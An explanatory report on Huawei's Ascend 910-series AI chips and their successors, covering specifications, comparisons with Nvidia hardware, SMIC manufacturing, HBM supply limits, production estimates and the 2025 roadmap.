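# Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chips, the roadmap after them, and what MindSpore can train on them

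## What are the Ascend 910, 910B and 910C, and how do they compare with Nvidia's chips?

The Ascend 910 series is a family of processors that Huawei designs for training and running neural networks. Huawei calls them neural processing units, or NPUs, and most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. They are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. The series has three generations: the 910 (2019), the 910B (2022) and the 910C (2024). Huawei launched MindSpore, an open-source framework, together with the 910. Developers use it to define a neural network and train it across many chips.

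A neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in large matrices. Chips train the network on many batches of text or images. For each batch, they run the data through the network, measure the error in the output, calculate how much each parameter contributed to that error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, and a large model's parameters do not fit on one chip, so a training chip needs fast arithmetic, plenty of fast memory and fast links to other chips. Running a finished model, called inference, requires the same things in different proportions.

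Vendors state arithmetic speed in TFLOPS (10^12 operations per second) or PFLOPS (10^15), but the figure means little unless the number format is also given. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats of 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. BF16 is another 16-bit format, with a wider range and fewer significant digits than FP16. INT8 and INT4 hold whole numbers. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second and halves the memory each number takes up, but makes rounding coarser.

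The word "chip" is also ambiguous. It can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished product and may hold several dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked inside the package. According to the research institute Epoch AI, thousands of short wires connect each stack to the processor die beside it, and they carry far more data than a circuit board could.

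CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks, is the software layer between MindSpore and the hardware. It includes the driver, the runtime and libraries of ready-made operations, and it turns a network's description into instructions for the chip. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the Chinese firm SiliconFlow, compare it to CUDA, the software layer under most work on Nvidia GPUs. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, can also run on the chips through an adapter.

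Huawei launched the Ascend 910 and MindSpore on 23 August 2019. That May, the US Department of Commerce had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it. Barrett reported in *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive* (2019) that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, expected the listing to last and said that the design-software firms Synopsys and Cadence could no longer work with the company.

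Huawei had planned to pair its chips with its own framework before the sanctions, however. In October 2018 it promised a "full-stack" range, from the silicon up to the tools for building applications. A new processor is of little use without software written for it, and the leading frameworks were American. In its launch statement, Huawei (2019) also argued that tuning the chip and framework together made training faster. It said the 910 with MindSpore trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, about twice as fast as "other mainstream training cards" running Google's TensorFlow, but it did not name the cards.

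### The Da Vinci core and the first 910

All three generations use the Da Vinci core, which Liao, Tu and colleagues presented at the Hot Chips conference in *DaVinci* (2019). Each core has three arithmetic units. The scalar unit works on single numbers to calculate addresses and run loops, and it issues instructions to the rest of the core. The vector unit applies one operation to a whole row of numbers, which suits sums, format conversions and the simple functions between a network's layers. The cube unit multiplies matrices.

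The cube unit supplies almost all of the chip's advertised performance. In one clock cycle it multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. The two matrices hold 512 numbers in total, and each number is used in 16 multiplications. Liao and colleagues gave 8 TFLOPS for each cube unit and 0.128 TFLOPS for each vector unit. Together, the chip's 32 cores provide the 256 TFLOPS in FP16 that Huawei advertised.

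Such units are hard to keep busy. By the same engineers' estimate, the arithmetic units of a training chip could take in about 2,000 times as much data per second as HBM can deliver. Small buffers inside each core help make up the difference by holding data for reuse, and software has to schedule the transfers into and out of them. An operation can run near the chip's peak speed if it reuses its data well, but bad scheduling leaves the cube idle. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix multiplication on the first 910, reports that a program must perform about 213 operations for every byte it fetches from HBM to keep the chip fully occupied, compared with 153 on Nvidia's A100 and 295 on the H100.

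The first 910 had one compute die of 456 mm², a smaller die for input and output, and four HBM stacks. It drew at most 310 watts. Its rated arithmetic throughput was more than twice that of Nvidia's V100, which Huawei's slides listed at 120 TFLOPS. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, an analyst's profile of the chip, the 910 was slower than the V100 in practice, and users mainly blamed the software.

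### The 910B and its variants

In 2020, US rules cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer of the first 910, and the redesigned 910B was made in mainland China. The 910B appeared in technical documents in October 2022. Huawei published few data sheets for it, so most of the publicly available specifications come from people who pieced them together. The fullest account is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which read the documentation of more than 20 server products.

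CSET found at least four models, the 910B1 to 910B4, with between 20 and 25 active cores and between 280 and 400 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Most have 64 GB of HBM at 1.6 TB/s. The 910B4 has half of both. (The names are a trap: Huawei also sold a version of the first-generation chip as the "910 B".)

The 910B has fewer cores than the first 910, but they are faster, and each has two vector units instead of one. According to *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025), the cube and vector units also became separate cores that can exchange data only through the shared cache or HBM. This slows the attention step of a language model, where a vector operation sits between two matrix multiplications and the intermediate results have to go through that shared memory each way. The 910B also supports more number formats. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration*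 (2026) lists INT4, INT8, FP16, BF16 and FP32 for its matrix unit, whereas the first 910 could not multiply FP32 matrices natively.

Published peak figures for "the 910B" differ, partly because some include the vector units and others count only the matrix units, called cubes. CSET multiplies the number of cores by the clock speed and by 8,704 operations per core per cycle. The cube accounts for 8,192 of these, and the two vector units evidently supply the other 512. For the 910B3, which has 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, the result is 313 TFLOPS. Without the vector units, the same chip reaches 294.9 TFLOPS, exactly the figure that *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives for the matrix units of a 20-core 910B. The 256 TFLOPS in *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) fits neither method, but matches Huawei's old figure for the first 910.

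The same counting method also overstates the improvement between generations. CSET compares the best 910, at 320 TFLOPS, with the best 910B, at 400. It attributes half of the 80 TFLOPS gain to a higher clock speed, a quarter to additional vector units, and a quarter to Huawei starting to include vector operations in the peak figure.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOPS, in the middle of the 910B range. Its memory bandwidth is higher, at 2.04 TB/s against the 910B's 1.6 TB/s, and its 80 GB version has a quarter more memory. On paper, the 910B is fairly well matched with the A100, which is two years older. But CSET judged that the first 910 fell short of the A100 in practice, despite similar claims for it, so the 910B's peak figures may not reflect its actual performance either.

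### The 910C: two dies in one package

Huawei increased performance again with the 910C by putting two compute dies in one package. Zuo and colleagues describe the dies as identical, joined by a fast connection inside the package and surrounded by eight memory stacks. Each die has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on attention algorithms for the chip, gives 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each die, and *SMC-AI* (2026) confirms the package totals of 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. Each half of a 910C is thus much like a 910B, so the full chip has about twice the 910B's memory and computing power.

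The 910C has no single official peak. Xue and colleagues report 378.9 TFLOPS per die from the matrix units, or 758 for the package. The efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, and so about 752 TFLOPS at 16 bits. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave 300 PFLOPS for a machine of 384 chips, or 781 TFLOPS each. These values differ by about 4 percent, which is small compared with the gap to Nvidia. Xu also said that the successor's 2 TB/s of link bandwidth is 2.5 times that of the 910C, which puts the 910C at about 0.8 TB/s.

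| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak 16-bit TFLOPS | 256 (Huawei); 320 for the best model (CSET) | 280 to 400, by model (CSET) | 752 to 781 (derived from Zuo and colleagues and Xu) |
| HBM capacity | 32 GB | 64 GB; 32 GB in the 910B4 | 128 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s; 0.8 TB/s in the 910B4 | 3.2 TB/s |
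| Links to other chips | three of 240 Gbit/s, plus two network ports of 100 Gbit/s (Liao and colleagues) | – | about 0.8 TB/s (derived from Xu) |
| Matrix formats | FP16, INT8 | FP32, FP16, BF16, INT8, INT4 | FP32, FP16, BF16, INT8 |

None of the three chips supports FP8 natively. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the best-known open models, uses FP8 for V3 and R1, so Huawei converts such models to INT8 for inference. Zuo and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, and its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

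### The 910C against the H100

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. The 910C reaches 76 to 79 percent of that peak and 96 percent of that bandwidth. It has 128 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H800, the variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

These comparisons are for whole packages. A single 910C die has only 38 percent of the H100's arithmetic throughput, and sources switch between die and package figures, sometimes without notice. In 2025 the market-research firm TrendForce relayed reports that the 910C reached 320 TFLOPS and "60-70%" of an H100's performance. These figures cannot both describe the package, since 320 is about a third of the H100's 989 TFLOPS. The 320 figure is probably for one die. A cluster of 384 packages contains 768 dies, so counting dies as chips doubles its apparent size.

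The most widely repeated measurement of the 910C has no published benchmark behind it, and the model, batch size and response time are unreported. Early in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reported that DeepSeek's tests had put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100 in inference. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traced the figure to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt. The journalist Connatser quoted a post on X by Yuchen Jin, whom Tom's Hardware places at DeepSeek. Jin attributed the figure to developers' experience and added that hand-written code did better. In the same Tom's Hardware article, Jin calls reliability in long training runs, which inference tests don't measure, a critical weakness of Chinese processors.

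Zuo and colleagues give far more detail. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 packages and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia hardware. Inference has two stages. In prefill the chips process the user's whole prompt at once, and in decode they generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each 910C handled 5,655 tokens per second in prefill, against 6,288 for an H100 running the open-source software SGLang, and 1,943 against 2,172 in decode. In both stages the 910C's speed was about 90 percent of the H100's. The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens per second assumes that work is divided perfectly evenly among the chips. On the same assumption the H100 reaches 7,417, so the ratio is still about 90 percent.

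So a well-tuned 910C came closer to the H100 than its peak arithmetic would suggest. Memory probably explains much of the decode result, because decode is often limited by memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same on the two chips. The authors prefer to divide throughput by peak TFLOPS, and on that measure the 910C is ahead, with 1.29 tokens per second per TFLOPS in decode against the H100's 1.10. But when arithmetic is not the bottleneck, this measure favours the chip with the lower peak.

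The comparison also calls for caution because Huawei engineers tuned the system for this one model and took the Nvidia results from other people's reports. The decode runs used different batch sizes, 96 requests per 910C and 128 per H100. The 910C reached 84 percent of the 2,325 tokens per second in DeepSeek's own test profile on the H800. These results don't contradict the 60 percent figure, which could well describe what developers got before months of optimisation. A buyer with an ordinary engineering team can expect performance between that figure and Huawei's tuned result.

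### The SuperPoD

Xu told the same audience in 2025 that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would build its computing power from very large groups of the chips it can get. Huawei calls such a group a SuperPoD. It consists of many servers linked closely enough to work as one machine.

In a conventional cluster, fast links connect the chips within a server, but traffic between servers uses a much slower network. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a computation that exchange the most data within one server. This is hard with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. The experts are on different chips, so every layer of the model produces a burst of traffic between chips.

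The Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. CloudMatrix384 is the cloud service that Huawei runs on it. Zuo and colleagues describe 48 servers, each with eight NPUs and four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs, in 12 cabinets. Four more cabinets contain only switches. Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol connects every NPU to every other. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, and latency is less than a microsecond higher.

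The effect shows in measurements. When the authors spread a model's experts over 256 dies, collecting the experts' results took 149 microseconds, against 360 on 256 H800 GPUs with a conventional network between servers. (Here, too, the count is of dies. The Huawei side of the test was 128 packages.)

Nvidia's nearest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

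| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 5.3× |
| Peak BF16 arithmetic | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7× |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6× |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1× |
| System power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |
| Power per TFLOPS | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3× |

NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOPS for the rack, but that figure applies only to matrices in which a fixed share of the entries are zeros the chip can skip. The peak for ordinary dense matrices is half that, 180 PFLOPS, and is the right figure to compare with Huawei's.

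Huawei gets a machine with more of everything, especially memory. The CloudMatrix384 has about twice as much HBM per PFLOPS as the Nvidia rack, which leaves room for long inputs and many simultaneous users alongside a model spread across the chips. A larger pool of chips is also easier to fill with jobs of different sizes. In a simulation based on real requests, Zuo and colleagues could allocate over 94 percent of the chips in a 384-chip SuperPoD, but less than 91 percent in a 224-chip one.

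Huawei's system needs more electricity and silicon than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Enough NVL72 racks to supply 300 PFLOPS would draw about 240 kW, well under half of what Huawei's system draws. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates a slightly larger gap, with Huawei using 2.5 times the power per operation. A Blackwell GPU also has two compute dies, so Huawei's system uses 768 large dies to do 1.7 times the arithmetic that an NVL72 rack does with 144. A country with ample electricity can supply the extra power, but the extra dies are a harder problem for a company that struggles to get enough dies and memory. Even so, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs with over 20 customers by September 2025.

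### Against the Nvidia chips of 2026

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's top chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes the GB300 as the top of Nvidia's inference range in August 2026, before the arrival of the next generation, Vera Rubin. Each GB300 GPU has 278 GB of usable memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. Its 16-bit speed matches the GB200's, which SemiAnalysis gives as 2,500 TFLOPS. A 910C has about 31 percent of the GB300's 16-bit speed, 46 percent of its memory and 40 percent of its bandwidth.

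The gap between the 910C and Nvidia's GB300 is wider in low-precision arithmetic. The GB300 can perform 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4. The 910C doesn't support FP4, and its INT8 peak is about 1,500 trillion. On paper, one GB300 therefore matches about ten 910Cs if a model works in four bits, though the ratio is closer to three to one for jobs that need 16 bits. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 adds FP8 and FP4, but Epoch AI rates its FP8 speed at only about half that of an H100.

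## Who makes the chips, and how many can be made?

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies mainly on other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made the first 910. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to the South China Morning Post, the rules apply to the Taiwanese company because its equipment contains American technology. Huawei then moved to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), mainland China's leading contract chipmaker. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), describes SMIC as the maker of all Huawei's high-volume chips. It also reports that Huawei is building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

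### How SMIC makes 7 nm dies with older machines

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet machines, whose wavelength is 193 nm. One exposure on such a machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart at best, counting from one line to the next. Yet SMIC's newest process, called N+3, has lines 32.5 nm apart in places, as James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports from a teardown. (Names like "7 nm" label a generation of manufacturing and no longer match any measurement on the chip.)

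The factory gets around the limit with multipatterning. It either splits one layer's pattern over several exposures, or coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and uses the films as new, closer lines. One round halves the spacing to about 40 nm, so the tightest layers of N+3 must need more than one. Each round adds coating, etching and alignment steps, so each machine produces fewer wafers and a small misalignment is more likely to spoil a die. Even so, N+3 fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre by Epoch AI's figures, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects the next step, N+4, to increase density by only 20 percent.

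An immature process reduces the yield of large dies most, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin it. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 18 percent of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 35 percent of the Ascend 950's roughly 400 mm² dies. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller. Huawei would therefore get about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good Ascend 950 dies per wafer, which is probably why it shrank the die.

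The 70 percent figure is an assumption, and Huawei can also use some faulty dies by switching off the bad cores. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

### Whose dies are in the 910B and 910C?

In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Analysts had long assumed that SMIC made every 910B. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo and notified the US authorities. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

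US officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report cited in Cao (2025), *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, and Epoch AI values the wafers at about $500 million, so the maximum would be about $1 billion, in line with the Reuters report.

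TechInsights later opened several samples of the 910C. All the compute dies it examined came from TSMC, and the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) limited this finding to "at least some" of the chips. A handful of samples cannot establish the share of TSMC dies in several hundred thousand chips.

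Shipment figures don't establish that share either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies, so the two years' shipments would contain about 2 million dies. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could have covered nearly all of them, but Patel and colleagues count SMIC dies among the shipments and expected SMIC to make far more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for.

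The best physical evidence of SMIC's own abilities is the Kirin 9030 Pro, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, which TechInsights confirmed SMIC made on its N+3 process. Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 on the same process. The phone chip shows that SMIC can produce transistors of this class in a commercial product, but it is weak evidence about the yield of an Ascend die, which is several times larger.

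### Why memory is the tighter limit

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Thousands of vertical metal connections join the thinned dies in a stack, and one bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. Chinese companies had hardly begun to make HBM when the US announced export controls on it on 2 December 2024. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, and by Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. China's total reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

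Processor dies were less scarce than HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC gave a third of that to the 910C, it would produce about 280,000 good dies a month even at the poor yield worked out above, enough for 1.7 million packages a year before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

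Most of the domestic supply comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), and its yields remain low. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output of HBM3E, a newer generation, was usable. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which relays Reuters, gives about 20 percent, which seems to be a 30 percent yield for the memory dies multiplied by a 70 percent yield for the later steps. CXMT began trial production in August and planned volume production for the end of the year.

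The Ascend 950 is the first of Huawei's AI chips to use memory Huawei designed itself, but the company has given few details of its production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI thinks CXMT is the likely supplier, with a smaller firm, XMC, adding some HBM. The 950 comes in two main versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the slower memory found in phones, because the modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. Reuters' sources, in RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), described a cheaper version with ordinary DDR memory and a more expensive one with HBM. Shan and Patel list HBM in the 950PR they tested. These accounts could all be right if Huawei sells several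 versions, but none identifies the manufacturer from the memory itself.

### The plan for 2026 and what came of it

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. According to the story as carried by The Japan Times, these numbers included dies in stock and Huawei's own estimates of yield, and 600,000 was roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated. Confusing dies with packages would produce a gap of this size, but the sources may just disagree.

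| Source and date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Packages shipped, all Ascends | 507,000 in 2024; 805,000 forecast for 2025 |
| The Japan Times, September 2025 | Huawei's plan for 2026 | 600,000 910C packages; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910C packages in 2026 with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
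| RTHK, March 2026 | Huawei's plan for 2026, 950PR packages | 750,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Packages produced, all Ascends | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Each chip has two compute dies, so the total is about 3 million dies, nearly twice the reported plan. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. If these figures are right, Huawei beat the plan mostly by changing products, making fewer 910Cs than intended and many chips that need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had expected fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

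The 1.5 million figure may be too high. In September 2026 Eric Xu said that there were not many 950PRs on the market, and that machines built on the 950DT would be supplied in volume starting at the end of the year or early in 2027. That leaves little time to ship 320,000 950DTs in 2026, although Huawei could have made them by the end of the year.

Expected revenue is another check on these volumes. Wu reported in the Financial Times that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which works out to $8,000 each for 1.5 million units. Reuters' sources gave a price of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for the cheaper 950PR, so 750,000 of them would bring in over $5 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 would add $6.4 billion. That would leave almost nothing for 430,000 910Cs, so either the 950DT sells for much less than $20,000 or fewer chips reach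 customers within the year.

Xu said Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 of its 384-chip SuperPoDs since the product's launch, which comes to at least 384,000 910Cs. A cluster of 256,000 cards was also being deployed and tested, but Xu did not say how many cards were in place.

### Can more Chinese memory close the gap?

Epoch AI argues that it cannot, at least by 2030. Its model starts from SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The model assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. The model then calculates how many chips Huawei can make with this memory and converts them into "H100 equivalents" by their peak arithmetic speed.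 With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei reaches just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

That gap is the product of two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips raise its advantage per gigabyte to about 9 times, so the combined gap is still about 100 times. More memory therefore helps Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve.

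The weakest assumption behind the 1 percent figure is that Chinese memory means only HBM. This leaves out chips like the 950PR, which made up half of Epoch AI's count for 2026. By Epoch AI's conversion, a 950 is worth about half an H100, so the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM equal 0.5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. Adding the 750,000 950PRs raises the share to about 2 percent. Adding chips that use foreign memory, from old stocks and smuggling, raises it to just under 4 percent.

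CXMT's yields could also improve faster than expected. But even with three times the HBM that Epoch AI assumes for 2028, Huawei's share would be only about 3 percent. Measuring memory bandwidth, which suits inference better than measuring arithmetic, also gives about 3 percent. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is much less certain, because it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But even if smuggling brought in ten times the domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's share would rise only to 11 percent.

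That conclusion is about worldwide output, however. The US government bars Nvidia from selling many of its chips to China, so a Chinese laboratory choosing what to buy cares more about how many Ascends it can get than about Nvidia's global sales.

At a press session on 17 September 2026, Xu said that Huawei could not come close to meeting Chinese demand and had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to the transcript in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026). Xu expected supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China. The Straits Times reports that Huawei had also raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing scarce components.

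Xu added that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in the Chinese market. 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), a second transcript, also includes his caveat that Nvidia's share is hard to measure and that the comparison rests on the data Huawei could collect. Xu gave no percentages and did not say whether the comparison was by units, revenue or computing power. The claim is plausible given the restrictions on Nvidia and compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because Huawei can lead in China with output equal to a few percent of Nvidia's worldwide total.

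### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan to make up for its weak processors is LogicFolding, which spreads a circuit over two or more stacked dies. The transistors stay the same size, but more fit above each square millimetre of the package. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on the facing dies directly, without solder, which allows far more connections than the joints in an HBM stack. Some signals can then travel a short distance vertically instead of along a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

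Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that its partly folded 2026 Kirin chip has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area, uses 41 percent less power and has a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power saving and the higher clock speed don't occur together. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running at 2.5 GHz and the old one at 2.75 GHz.

The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Heat is one obstacle to stacking AI dies, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat escapes less easily from a stack. Yield is the other obstacle. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies. For 800 mm² dies with the same density of defects, Epoch AI estimates that about 1 percent of stacks would. That assumes nobody tests the dies before bonding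 them. Equipment that picks out working dies first would avoid much of the loss, and US rules do not restrict its sale to China. Even then, each finished chip would use at least two good dies.

Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also use stacked dies and start from a 1.6 nm-class process.

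## What did the 2025 roadmap promise, and what has been delivered?

On 18 September 2025, at Huawei's annual Connect conference in Shanghai, Eric Xu set out three generations of Ascend chips to follow the 910C. Xu promised a new generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last.

| Plan of September 2025 | 950PR | 950DT | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Q1 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 | Q4 2028 |
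| FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | at least 12 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | about 2.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

The 950PR's memory figures come from Epoch AI, since Xu gave none. Xu said the 960 would double the 950's memory and memory bandwidth, so the table's 960 figures for both are twice the 950DT's. The 960's link bandwidth is the planned total for a SuperPoD, 34 PB/s, divided by the SuperPoD's 15,488 chips.

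Besides FP8 and FP4, the 950 supports HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which Xu said is nearly as precise as FP16. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward when the data are scattered. The 950 can also run many small threads side by side, as CUDA programs do, and it fetches memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512.

### One die, two chips

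The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die but different memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

A rough calculation shows why prefill can manage with slower memory. In FP8 each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. A chip reading a 1,000-token prompt therefore performs about 2,000 operations for every byte of parameters it fetches. A chip writing answers for 100 users at once performs only about 200, because each user gets one new token per pass. The best 950PR needs about 570 operations per byte to stay fully occupied, and the best 950DT about 260. Prefill keeps either chip busy. In decode both chips wait for memory, and the DT's faster memory makes it about 2.5 times as fast. (This assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and it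 ignores the stored context that decode also has to reread.)

Xu grouped recommendation with prefill because both need heavy arithmetic but only modest memory bandwidth. Training needs fast memory and fast links, because the chips constantly exchange results. Using separate chips for these workloads also lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the chip that benefits most. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth, rather than to Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs.

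### Is the 950 faster than the 910C?

The 950's 1 PFLOPS is not directly comparable with the 910C's 0.78 PFLOPS, because the first figure is for FP8 and the second is for 16-bit arithmetic. According to Lockwood's notes on the Ascend line, which summarise Huawei's white paper on the 950, the best version of the 950DT reaches 547 TFLOPS in FP16 and BF16. That is 70 to 73 percent of the 910C's speed, so the newer chip is slower in the formats both chips support.

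| | 910C | 950DT, best version | 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 752 to 781 TFLOPS | 547 TFLOPS | 486 TFLOPS |
| 8-bit | about 1,500 (INT8) | 1,034 (FP8) | 919 (FP8) |
| FP4 | – | 2,007 | 1,783 |
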